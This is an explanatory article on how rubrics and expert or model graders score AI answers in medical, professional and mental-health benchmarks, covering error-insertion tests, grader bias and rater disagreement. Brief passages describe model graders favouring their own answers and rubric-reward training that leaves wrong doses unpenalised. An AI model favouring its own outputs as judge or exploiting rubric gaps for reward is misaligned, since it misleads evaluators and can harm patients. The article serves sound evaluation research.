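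A model inserted 13 types of error from the medical literature into answers. These included wrong doses, invented studies, missing safety steps and advice to wait when the patient needs urgent care. Two other models first had to agree that the error type suited the answer. Each altered answer then had to pass an automatic check on the size of the edit, and a model had to confirm that the error was plausible and could affect the patient's care. This produced 1,921 pairs from 458 questions.

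Twelve reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) looked at a sample of 117 pairs. Two reviewers judged each pair, and in 80.3% of the reviews they said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. In one pair, the original answer suggested paracetamol or ibuprofen for a child with an ear infection, and the altered answer suggested aspirin, which can cause a rare but serious illness in children.

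The score fell in only 31.1% of pairs. It stayed exactly the same in 57.7%, and in 11.2% the answer with the error scored higher. The results varied widely by type of error:

| Inserted error | Score fell | Score unchanged | Score rose | No specific criterion covered the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent case treated as non-urgent | 72.8% | 23.6% | 3.7% | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 34.0% | 5.6% | 45% |
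| Drug unsafe for this patient | 56.7% | 38.7% | 4.6% | 47% |
| Important step left out | 33.6% | 55.8% | 10.6% | 35% |
| Wrong dose | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% | 72% |
| Invented evidence | 18.8% | 65.6% | 15.6% | 95% |
| Wrong numerical threshold | 15.8% | 71.9% | 12.3% | 88% |

The last column explains most of the pattern. A physician writing a rubric for a patient with chest pain can foresee that some models won't recommend going to hospital, and can write a criterion for that. But nobody can list every number a model might get wrong or every study it might invent. In the example of the woman with the head injury, answer A could also recommend ten times the normal dose of paracetamol and still score 64%, because none of the five criteria mentions paracetamol.

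This explanation fits omissions less well. The rubrics usually covered the missing step, yet the score fell in only a third of pairs. Perhaps the rest of the answer was often close enough to satisfy the grader.

The grader also causes some of the misses and probably many of the score increases. When Farrow and colleagues graded all the pairs again with the same model, 13% of the outcomes changed. On a similar set of pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the altered answer a lower score 39.8% of the time, compared with 30.8% for GPT-4.1. A better grader therefore helps, but most of the errors still don't lower the score.

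Longer rubrics didn't solve the problem either. They produced fewer ties, but the extra criteria were about as likely to favour the wrong answer as the right one, because most of them had nothing to do with the error.

The overall figures include many errors of debatable importance. Invented evidence made up 23% of the pairs, and reviewers split evenly on whether it would change a patient's care, since some of the fake studies supported true claims. Without those pairs, the share of scores that fell rises only to about a third. Reviewers all agreed that every wrong dose and threshold they saw could change a patient's care, yet these were among the errors the rubrics covered worst.

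A more serious limitation is that the errors came from a model instructed to make them. In ordinary use, models may make more of the mistakes that physicians anticipate, in which case rubrics would work better than they did in this experiment. The original answers may also have already contained errors.

Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. They first added their 13 error types to the rubric as general criteria, such as a penalty for citing a fictional study. GPT-4.1 then flagged 90.6% of the invented evidence. But when they substituted 30 real studies published after 2024, it marked 29 as fabricated, apparently because they were not in its training data.

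The second remedy was to split each answer into separate claims and check them with a web search. This flagged roughly 78% of the inserted errors in pairs that the rubric scored equally. It also flagged the original wording in 55.3% of cases, so a physician would still have to sort the real errors from the false alarms.

These gaps can affect models' behavior as well as their scores, because some developers now use rubric scores as a reward in training. A model trained this way is not penalized for getting a dose wrong if no criterion mentions the dose. Rubric-writing is also growing. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 model responses and that their feedback becomes rubrics and other evaluation criteria.

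### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026 to test how well models help clinicians with their own work, such as reasoning about a diagnosis, writing notes and finding research. It is much smaller than HealthBench, with 525 tasks selected from 15,079 candidates, but each task received much more attention. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review written for clinicians, at least three physicians worked on each task.

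In the first phase, a physician held a conversation with a model, wrote the rubric and rated the response from 1 to 7. Some physicians were using ChatGPT for Clinicians in their ordinary work, while others were trying to make it fail. In the second phase, another physician independently reviewed how realistic and difficult the conversation was and how good the rubric was. In the third, an adjudicator settled any ambiguities and confirmed that the example was clinically accurate. Altogether, 190 physicians from 50 countries took part.

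This protects against one physician's odd opinion better than HealthBench's process did for most of its criteria. But adjudication produces a single rubric even when physicians working separately would have disagreed. A model whose answer matches the overruled physician's view loses the points, and the score doesn't show that the question was disputed.

OpenAI also deliberately made the test hard. About a third of the examples come from attempts to make models fail, and difficult conversations are overrepresented by a factor of 3.5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. As with Humanity's Last Exam, selecting for failure risks collecting faulty marking standards, which makes the second and third phases more important. Because the examples were selected this way, a score of 50 doesn't imply that a model fails half the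 time in a clinic.

For a human baseline, OpenAI gave each task to a physician in the relevant specialty, with unlimited time and web access but no AI. The physicians scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0. The scoring deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 to stop models from gaining points through length, so an answer of 4,000 characters loses about six points.

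The physicians' low score probably doesn't reflect their competence, because they were specialists with unlimited time and other physicians had written the criteria. The largest gap was in writing and documentation, where they scored 32.1 and ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 64.1. Doctors may well write worse notes than the model, but the rubrics may also give points for details that a doctor wouldn't think worth writing down. OpenAI developed both the test and the winning product, and its idea of a good clinical answer probably influenced both.

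The Professional rubrics were reviewed more carefully, but they average 2.16 criteria per task, compared with 11.45 in the HealthBench sample that Farrow and colleagues used. When the Oxford group inserted errors into answers to the Professional tasks, the score fell in 7.0% of pairs and stayed the same in 89.2%. Three physicians can correct or remove a bad criterion, but with only about two criteria per task, the grader doesn't check for most errors.

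## Expert rubrics applied by models and non-experts: ProfBench

OpenAI checked HealthBench's model grader against physicians on only the 34 criteria that recur across conversations. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark NVIDIA released that October, allows a fuller check of model graders against experts. Chemists, physicists, consultants and financiers wrote its tasks and criteria, then marked three models' answers against every criterion. This produced 7,347 yes-or-no judgments, each on whether one answer met one criterion.

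Each of the 80 tasks took an expert 10 to 20 hours, or 800 to 1,600 hours in all. As in HealthBench, a model then applies the criteria to new answers, which costs a few dollars in ProfBench. This division of labour assumes that a criterion's wording is all a grader needs to apply it. Wang and colleagues follow this assumption strictly by showing their grader the answer and one criterion but not the task.

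### Writing and marking the tasks

An outside company recruited 38 people in eight countries. Consultants generally needed two years at a large firm such as McKinsey or Deloitte, financiers two years at a selective bank, and scientists a PhD from one of the world's top 100 universities. The recruits averaged about five years' experience after their last degree, compared with 14 years for GDPval's contributors.

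The tasks are ones the experts might give a junior colleague. One finance task is to write an investment memo on how a vaccine fund raised money on capital markets. A chemistry task is to calculate volumes, concentrations and acidity as an alkali neutralises a mixture of two acids. Nobody could use a language model at any stage, and each task went through four steps:

1. An expert wrote the task, and a reviewer with experience in the field sent it back until it was clear.
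2. The expert wrote between 15 and 59 yes-or-no criteria, justified each one and weighted it from 1 (additional) to 4 (critical).
3. The reviewer commented on every criterion. Reviewers wanted changes to 41.4% of them.
4. The expert marked answers from OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek's R1 against each criterion, and the reviewer checked the marks.

The score is calculated as in HealthBench, except that no criterion carries negative points. GPT-5 did best in 2025 with 65.9% overall, and its scores ranged from 49.3% in physics to 80.0% in consulting.

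To test the marks, Wang and colleagues had two more experts in the same field re-mark 1,127 pairs. Fleiss' kappa was 0.912, far above the figure of about 0.36 for HealthBench's physicians. The answers met about half of the criteria overall, so lopsided marks don't distort the kappa, which corresponds to raw agreement of about 96%. Many criteria leave little room for opinion because they concern whether a particular number, fact or step appears in the answer. The experts may also have learned the same marking conventions from the company that managed them.

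### Measuring a grader's bias

A grader can be too generous without affecting a ranking, as long as it is equally generous to every model. For each of the three models $m$, Wang and colleagues therefore calculate how far the grader's marks exceed the experts' on average:

$$b_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(g_i - h_i)$$

Here $g_i$ is 1 if the grader marks criterion $i$ as met and 0 if not, and $h_i$ is the expert's mark. The bias index is the largest of the three values minus the smallest. The table gives some results in percentage points.

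| Grader | o3 | R1 | Grok 4 | Bias index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +5.5 | +4.6 | +5.0 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | −14.5 | −2.1 | −0.7 | 13.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −6.5 | −5.2 | −10.2 | 5.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

GPT-4.1 marks too many criteria as met, which raises every model's score by about five points and hardly affects their ranking. GPT-4.1 nano grades o3 so much more harshly than the other two models that o3, the strongest of the three, would rank last.

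Wang and colleagues ranked graders by macro-F1 (the agreement measure used for HealthBench's grader) minus the bias index. They chose GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that tied for first with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had it reason at length about physics, chemistry and style, and only briefly about everything else. They chose this split after seeing results on the same answers, so the model's score may be slightly too high.

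The chosen grader's mistakes on single criteria largely cancel out in the totals. It gave o3 53.5%, Grok 4 50.5% and R1 46.8%, while the experts' marks give 52.7%, 51.8% and 46.1%. The order is the same and no score is off by more than 1.3 points. But the experts' marks put o3 0.9 points ahead of Grok 4, and the grader's put it 3.0 points ahead, so a lead of two or three points may come from the grader's mistakes.

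The index also can't detect a preference for any model outside the three. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had no Gemini answers to mark, so its low bias index doesn't show that it would mark them fairly. This gap is serious because Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that graders favour their own answers even on criteria that a program can check. When an answer failed such a criterion, some graders were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if the answer was their own. On HealthBench, this preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Combining several graders reduced the preference but did not remove it. Hiding the models' names would do little, according to *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers in which revealing the names barely changed the bias.

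### What a run costs

Marking the public half of ProfBench's expert-labelled pairs cost $0.70 with GPT-OSS-120B and $41.46 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testing a new model costs more because the model has to write the answers. A run with o3 cost $48 at 16 answers per task. Wang and colleagues put the cost of a HealthBench run at up to $300. GDPval's human comparisons would cost roughly $170,000 per model.

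They then cut the $48 to about $12 by having the model write more answers to tasks on which its scores vary and fewer to tasks on which they are steady. If task $i$ has variance $v_i$ and the model answers it $n_i$ times, the variance of the average score over $N$ tasks is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{v_i}{n_i}$$

Suppose two tasks have variances of 400 and 25, and ten answers can be split between them. Giving five to each makes the sum 400/5 + 25/5 = 85, while giving eight to the first and two to the second makes it 400/8 + 25/2 = 62.5. The second split therefore gives a more precise average.

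### What the criteria leave unwritten

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, used ProfBench's expert marks to choose a grader for their own research on rubrics written by models. On more than 3,400 pairs, the small model GPT-5 mini agreed with the experts with a kappa of 0.581. When non-experts re-marked 367 criteria, they matched the expert's mark 64.0% of the time (kappa 0.281), while GPT-5 mini matched 72.5% of the same marks (kappa 0.455).

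The 367 criteria were probably harder than average, because GPT-5 mini did worse on them than on the full set. Non-experts might therefore do better on a typical sample, but they would need to improve a lot to match the 0.912 agreement among ProfBench's experts.

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) describes a similar gap for written summaries. Two model graders' ratings of coherence, consistency and relevance were much closer to experts' ratings than crowd workers' ratings were. Both the models and the crowd workers tended to disagree with the experts on fluency.

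ProfBench's reviewers insisted that each criterion make sense by itself. If experts agree on how to apply a criterion but other careful readers don't, the experts are probably using something the criterion's author didn't write down.

Some of this is knowledge of the subject. One chemistry criterion requires an answer to identify "the mechanism of the ylide formation" as a type of substitution reaction. Chemists usually make an ylide, a reagent for joining carbon atoms, in two steps. A substitution produces a salt, and a base then removes a proton from it to give the ylide. The answer described both steps, but the grader, GPT-OSS-120B, failed it because the substitution makes the salt, not the ylide. Wang and colleagues list this as the grader's mistake, but by the usual textbook account the grader was right about the criterion's wording. The chemist who wrote the criterion probably meant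 the whole preparation, and another chemist would have understood that.

Experts also leave marking conventions out of their rubrics. Another criterion requires the answer to define the amount of hydrazine by a certain formula. The answer used the formula in a calculation without stating it separately, and the grader passed it but the expert didn't. Knowing more chemistry wouldn't help a grader decide whether using a formula counts as defining it.

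Tkachenko and colleagues excluded ProfBench's chemistry tasks from their comparison of rubrics because they found vague or hedged criteria and inconsistent demands for numerical precision. One criterion does state a tolerance, accepting a volume of 0.11938 litres, give or take 0.001. Without it, a chemist could use the accuracy of the equipment to decide whether 0.12 was close enough, but someone who had never worked in a laboratory would have to guess. The wording of the chemistry criteria may explain why GPT-OSS-120B's macro-F1 was only 68.9 in chemistry, compared with 89.5 in physics.

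A rubric's author can fix many of these problems by adding a tolerance or an example of an answer that barely passes. Models can't reliably make these fixes for them. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying rubrics without any human marks made model graders agree more with one another but no more with people. The models had converged on a shared reading of each criterion, which wasn't necessarily what its author meant.

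### RAND compares five ways of grading

The way a model receives the rubric also affects its marks. At the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested this on four datasets with expert scores: school essays, answers about biology techniques, chatbots' responses to harmful requests, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier. They compared five methods:

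- **Single rubric:** the model gets the whole rubric and the answer in one prompt.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- **List of items:** the grader checks one listed requirement at a time, and a program adds up the passes.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model splits a general rubric into weighted sub-criteria.
- **Prompt optimisation:** a program tries different instructions and keeps those that work best on artificial examples.

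The table shows GPT-4.1's average distance from the expert score, as a percentage of the scale. Dev and colleagues used the list of items for biology and DNA orders, and decomposition for essays and harmful requests.

| Dataset | Single rubric | Metaprompting | List or decomposition | Prompt optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 13.4 | 13.1 | 13.6 | 20.2 |
| Biology answers | 12.0 | 12.9 | 14.4 | 12.2 |
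| Harmful requests | 9.8 | 43.6 | 23.5 | 46.9 |
| DNA orders | 3.8 | 13.3 | 8.6 | 18.8 |

The single rubric did best on three datasets and almost matched the best result on essays. Its lead over the runner-up was negligible in biology, about 5 points on DNA orders and 14 on harmful requests.

RAND's headline result is larger, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 points, but it comes from comparing different models that all used a single rubric, not from comparing the five methods. The reduction is relative to weaker graders, GPT-4.1 nano and an older model called Prometheus, so it mostly reflects the choice of model.

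The single rubric wasn't best for every model either. On the biology answers, a list of items cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle to track many requirements at once. They tested only five models, all now old and none a reasoning model, so newer graders may behave differently.

These results are not a reason to abandon separate criteria like ProfBench's. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, distinguishes holistic rubrics, which produce one overall judgement, from atomic ones made of yes-or-no statements. RAND's essay rubric is holistic, and having a model split it into separate statements didn't help. In ProfBench, experts wrote the statements themselves.

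Dev and colleagues also ran a small pilot with non-experts, three for the essays and three for biology. GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than theirs on the essays and 1.5 points lower in biology, though the biology difference was not statistically significant. The model cost less than a thousandth as much as the non-experts.

### Giving the grader an expert's work

ProfBench's grader judges responses using only the expert's criteria. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) also gives its grader an answer written by a person. The benchmark has 1,050 examples across 11 tasks, such as summarising a legal case or writing a clinical note. Each task has a checklist that experts designed or that builds on an established protocol. The checklist for legal summaries has 26 items and took more than ten hours to write.

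For each item, such as the remedy a plaintiff wants, a model extracts the relevant passages from the human's text and the AI system's text. GPT-4o then compares them. Precision is the share of items on which the human's text supports the AI system's, and recall is the share on which the AI system's text contains what the human wrote. The F1 score combines the two. The best model in 2025 averaged an F1 score of only 26.8%. Models wrote something relevant on more than 67% of the items, but the content was often wrong.

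Ruan and colleagues used both people and models to check the extraction on two tasks, and found it more than 90% faithful and complete. They checked GPT-4o's comparisons only against those of another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and not against experts' comparisons. The two models' agreement (kappa) was 0.81 to 0.89.

A reference answer can also make the marking too narrow. Tkachenko and colleagues tried using expert answers to find missing criteria, but abandoned this because the new criteria turned one expert's choices into requirements. Two good lawyers may summarise the same case differently, so models may lose some points on ExpertLongBench for reasonable differences.

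ByteDance's *Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the grader an example of expert marking. The benchmark has 1,346 tasks in fields including finance, law and education. A model drafts each rubric and experts revise it. Experts then mark GPT-5's answer to the task, explaining each mark, and senior experts check their work. The grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives this marked example before it grades another model's answer to the same task.

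The example can show some of what a rubric leaves out, such as how close a number has to be. It can't help with a problem that didn't come up in GPT-5's answer. It also takes so much expert work that Liu and colleagues tested models on only 245 of the tasks.

ProfBench compared the grader with experts. The two agreed 52 percentage points more often than they disagreed, which would mean 76% agreement and 24% disagreement if there were no ties. Gemini 2.5 Pro also ranked its own answers last among those of 14 models, so it showed no obvious bias towards them.

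### When to keep paying experts

The case for using models instead of crowd workers is strong because models are far cheaper and, in these comparisons, usually came closer to expert marks. They are also consistent. When Tkachenko and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini eight times, its marks agreed on 97.2% of criteria.

The case for replacing experts is much weaker, because grading more answers makes a score more precise but doesn't remove an error that the grader makes every time. There is also no standard correction for such errors. GPT-4.1 was too lenient on ProfBench, while in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) three model graders were stricter than experts about whether research plans met their criteria. When those graders voted on which of two plans was better, they matched the experts' majority 69.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.30.

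Experts can also notice a serious mistake that no criterion mentions, like those that HealthBench's rubrics missed.

Models aren't ready to write the criteria alone either. Tkachenko and colleagues had models write rubrics for four benchmarks, then ranked eight models' answers to each task twice, once with those rubrics and once with the experts'. Even for the best automatic method they tested, the average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.43, where 1 would mean the same order. They recommend that experts review every rubric a model writes.

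A sensible compromise is to let a model do most of the marking and have experts mark a sample of answers from each new generation of models. ProfBench's experts marked answers from three models, all from mid-2025, so their marks can't show how well GPT-OSS-120B grades the subtler mistakes of newer models. Checking one new model on all 80 tasks would take about 2,450 yes-or-no judgements, far less work than writing the tasks and rubrics took.

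## Psychiatrists and counsellors disagree about mental-health answers

ProfBench's experts nearly always agreed on whether an answer met a criterion. Judging whether a chatbot has responded well to someone in distress is much harder, because no laboratory test can determine it and the consequences may take months to appear. Developers therefore rely on clinicians' judgement, even though clinicians disagree about what helps.

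In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) measured how much three psychiatrists differed in rating AI answers about mental health. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as depression, psychosis and addiction, varying the severity of the symptoms and how openly the user described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages. After spending 90 minutes discussing the rubric and practising, the psychiatrists rated all 360 answers on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model wrote each one.

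| Factor | Rater A's mean | Rater B's mean | Rater C's mean | Single-rater ICC | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 | −0.024 |
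| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Practical advice and encouragement | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 | 0.209 |

Every ICC is poor by any usual standard. Part of the reason may be that the answers were similar in quality, which lowers an ICC. Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) compared model graders with human experts in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* and found a pattern that fits this explanation. The ICCs for consistency were 0.85 to 0.95 on guidance, where the experts' average scores for nine models ranged from 3.07 to 4.51, but 0.26 to 0.69 on safety, where the averages ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96.

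The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers to suicidal users than about most others. Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement as the average distance of the three ratings from their mean, which was 0.602 points for answers that might reinforce hallucinations, 0.598 for suicide, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD is only 0.14 points on a five-point scale, but seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned suicide or self-harm. Jafari and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists tolerate different amounts of risk and differ over how firmly a chatbot should direct a user in danger.

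### Krippendorff's alpha and negative agreement

Krippendorff's alpha compares how much raters disagree with how much they would disagree by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same answer, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn at random from all answers and raters. As with kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. On an ordered scale, it can also count a three-point gap as a larger disagreement than a one-point gap.

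A negative alpha means that ratings of the same answer differ more than ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. Suppose one psychiatrist gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2. They disagree every time, but two ratings drawn at random from the pool differ only about half the time, so alpha is about 1 − 1/0.5, or −1. Cohen's kappa would be 0, because it calculates chance agreement from how often each rater gives each score.

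The alpha of −0.203 for boundaries arose in much the same way. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, while Rater A mostly used 3, 4 and 5. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A rated 4. The ICC for boundaries is slightly above zero, so the three psychiatrists' rankings were weakly similar. The alpha is negative because their standards were far apart, not because they ranked the answers in opposite orders.

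### Three outlooks on the same answer

Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist afterwards and concluded that the three had different clinical outlooks. To see how these could affect ratings, suppose a man tells a model that he is drinking more, his hangovers are affecting his work and his wife wants him to cut back. The model gives him a sensible list of ways to drink less and suggests seeing a doctor. The answer has little warmth and doesn't mention that it comes from an AI.

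- **Rater A put safety first.** A's opening question was "could this hurt someone?" This answer would probably do well, because it contains nothing dangerous. A would also accept its boundaries, since it doesn't claim to be therapy and it recommends professional help.
- **Rater B cared most about whether the user would seek help.** B worried about safe answers "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat", and would probably mark this one down.
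- **Rater C stressed culture and circumstances.** C gave high marks for boundaries only when an answer reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, so this one would get a low mark. C might also object that the answer assumes the man can afford a doctor and has people around him who would support the visit.

The interviews explain the split over boundaries well, but are less convincing about the other disagreements. Only one person held each outlook, so it could reflect a school of thought or a personal habit. The researchers were also looking for explanations of patterns they had already found. No psychiatrist rated the same answer twice, so some of the disagreement could come from individual psychiatrists rating inconsistently.

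Rater C's average harm scores of 4.73 and 4.78 show that C found the answers the least harmful of the three raters, since a 5 in the rubric means "no foreseeable harm". Jafari and colleagues interpret the scores as showing that C found the answers the most harmful, which would fit a strict outlook. But C was strict about disclaimers and empathy and lenient about harm, which is harder to explain by a single outlook.

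### How many raters an average needs

The usual remedy for disagreement is to average more raters. If one rater's marks have reliability $\rho$, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ raters:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

If the single-rater ICC is 0.25, the average of nine raters' scores has a reliability of (9 × 0.25) / (1 + 8 × 0.25) = 2.25 / 3, or 0.75. For boundaries, where the single-rater ICC is 0.087, it takes 32 raters to reach 0.75. The average of the three psychiatrists' scores has a reliability of only 0.22 on boundaries and 0.56 on active listening, the factor on which their reliability is highest.

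*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) is a Japanese study with a larger panel. Its 15 counselling experts rated 18 conversations in which one AI model played the counsellor and another the client. They used scales from motivational interviewing, in which the counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for changing. The experts had no joint training in applying the scales.

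On four of the five scales, the single-rater ICC was between 0.20 and 0.26, close to the psychiatrists' figures. Kiuchi and colleagues also report reliabilities of 0.79 to 0.84 for averaged ratings, but those values match an average over all 15 experts, and only eight to ten rated each conversation. Recalculating for nine raters gives 0.69 to 0.76. Kiuchi and colleagues warn against treating their averaged figures as the reliability of the actual scores.

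Even so, the experts' average ratings were good enough to show a difference between two versions of a GPT-4-turbo counsellor. The version that followed a structured counselling procedure scored 0.83 to 1.11 points higher on those four scales than the version given only a minimal instruction.

The fifth scale measured how well the counsellor responded when a client argued against changing. Its single-rater ICC was 0.03, so it would take 97 raters to reach 0.75. But the simulated clients hardly ever resisted, so the experts had little to rate. Simulating clients who argue back would probably improve this scale far more than adding another 80 experts.

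### Whose view an average represents

Jafari and colleagues object that averaging treats a difference in outlook as measurement error. The resulting score may not represent any psychiatrist's view.

On boundaries, if psychiatrist A gives an answer 4 and psychiatrist C gives it 2, the average is 3. The rubric describes a 3 as a partial disclaimer, such as "I'm not a doctor", in an answer that is still slightly too directive, but neither psychiatrist thinks the answer fits that description. Recruiting 32 psychiatrists would produce a steadier average, but its value would depend on how many of them think like A and how many like C. The Spearman–Brown formula doesn't reveal this problem because it estimates only how closely another panel from the same population would reproduce the average.

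The objection matters less when the aim is to compare models, because an average can show that experts tend to prefer one system, as the Japanese panel did, even if it matches no one's opinion. But averaging doesn't guarantee a fair compromise. C gave nearly every answer a 2 for boundaries, so C's stricter marks lower every model's score by about the same amount and hardly affect the ranking, which A and B would largely decide.

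Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would help. They argue that long discussions could make experts conform to the group instead of judging independently. But some of the dispute over boundaries comes from combining separate questions in one scale. Psychiatrists could easily agree on whether an answer says it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help. They would then disagree only about how much it matters if either is missing.

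### How VERA-MH got clinicians to agree

VERA-MH, a benchmark from the mental-health company Spring Health, tests how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. A language model plays the user, following a profile that clinicians helped develop, and talks with the chatbot under test. Raters then judge the whole conversation on five dimensions separately: whether the chatbot notices possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human help, is supportive, and respects the limits of an AI.

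Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025) report in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* that, in an early trial, two clinicians rating the same conversation gave different ratings 57% of the time. The clinicians had received little training, and the response options were hard to tell apart.

The team then rewrote the rubric and turned it into a series of narrow questions. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe the procedure, which now has up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no:

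1. The rater checks whether the user showed any sign of suicide risk. If not, the remaining dimensions are "not relevant".
2. Within each dimension, the rater answers questions about possible failures, starting with the most dangerous.
3. The first "yes" settles the rating as either "high potential for harm" or "suboptimal but low potential for harm", and the rater moves to the next dimension.
4. A chatbot earns "best practice" only if the rater reaches the end without finding a failure.

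In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians used a 30-item form of this kind to rate 90 conversations, with three clinicians per conversation. Their overall alpha was 0.77. Pairs of clinicians differed in 229 of 1,350 comparisons (17%), while ratings drawn at random would have differed about 72% of the time.

Belli and colleagues credit the question-by-question format with making clinicians more consistent. It probably helped, but the team also changed the response options, trained the raters and gave them feedback after every 30 conversations. Nobody tested these changes separately, so their individual effects are unknown.

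Some serious disagreements remained. The most common kind, 27.5% of the total, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". This can happen when raters differ on a single question, because one "yes" can move a rating from the best category to the worst.

### Why 0.77 and 0.295 are not comparable

The psychiatrists' figure is an ICC for their best factor, rated on a five-point scale, while VERA-MH's is an alpha for unordered categories, pooled over five dimensions. Because the statistics differ, we can't conclude that VERA-MH's clinicians agreed almost three times as well, even though their figure is almost three times as high. The psychiatrists' pooled alpha of 0.147 is a closer comparison, but three other differences remain.

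VERA-MH's conversations varied more. Clinicians rated 31% of the dimensions as best practice, 34% as suboptimal and 24% as potentially harmful, so they had clear differences to agree on. The raters were also more alike. All six worked for Spring Health, whereas Jafari and colleagues had chosen psychiatrists with different specialties and orientations. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared employer, with its own training and rules on risk, may have raised agreement.

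The most important difference is that the psychiatrists rated how good an answer was, while VERA-MH's clinicians mostly checked whether a chatbot had done particular things. A fairer test would have both groups rate the same conversations with both rubrics.

Narrow questions also make it easier to use a model grader. GPT-4o's alpha against the clinicians' majority rating was 0.81. This doesn't mean GPT-4o is more reliable than the clinicians, because a majority rating removes some individual errors. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support, also warns about comparing models with an average of experts. When Bentley and colleagues counted GPT-4o as one more rater alongside the clinicians, the alpha was 0.76. The four models they tested as graders also missed 15% to 23% of the clinicians' majority ratings that indicated potential harm.

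### What narrower questions remove

Some of the disagreement that narrow questions remove is certainly noise. With broad scales, raters may fall back on a general impression. The psychiatrists' scores for severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91, and Rater B's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.90, although these are separate qualities in the rubric. Raters are less likely to rely on a general impression when asked whether the chatbot gave the user a crisis line.

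The people who wrote VERA-MH's rubric also settled some questions for the raters in advance. The rubric counts failing to tell users that they are talking to an AI as suboptimal, which is close to Rater C's position. A clinician who thinks like Rater A has to apply that rule anyway, so the disagreement remains but no longer affects alpha. Settling questions this way is reasonable for a safety test if the rule is public and open to challenge. Spring Health published the rubric and invited comments for 60 days.

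Other ways of raising agreement discard more of what a benchmark is meant to measure. *TherapyGym* (2026), a benchmark for therapy chatbots, uses a standard scale for rating cognitive therapists but excludes two of its dimensions because experts' scores for them agreed too poorly. One is guided discovery, a central skill in cognitive therapy, in which the therapist uses questions to help patients reach their own conclusions. Dropping this dimension made the scores more reliable but weakened the benchmark's content validity, because a chatbot that simply lectures its users no longer loses points for lacking the skill.

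Merging rating categories loses less information. *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (2026) reduced a five-point scale to "inadequate" (1 or 2) and "adequate or better" (3 to 5) before measuring agreement. This ignores the difference between a passable answer and an excellent one, but keeps the distinction that matters most for safety. It wouldn't have resolved the psychiatrists' disagreement over boundaries, because C's 2s would count as inadequate and A's 4s as adequate or better.

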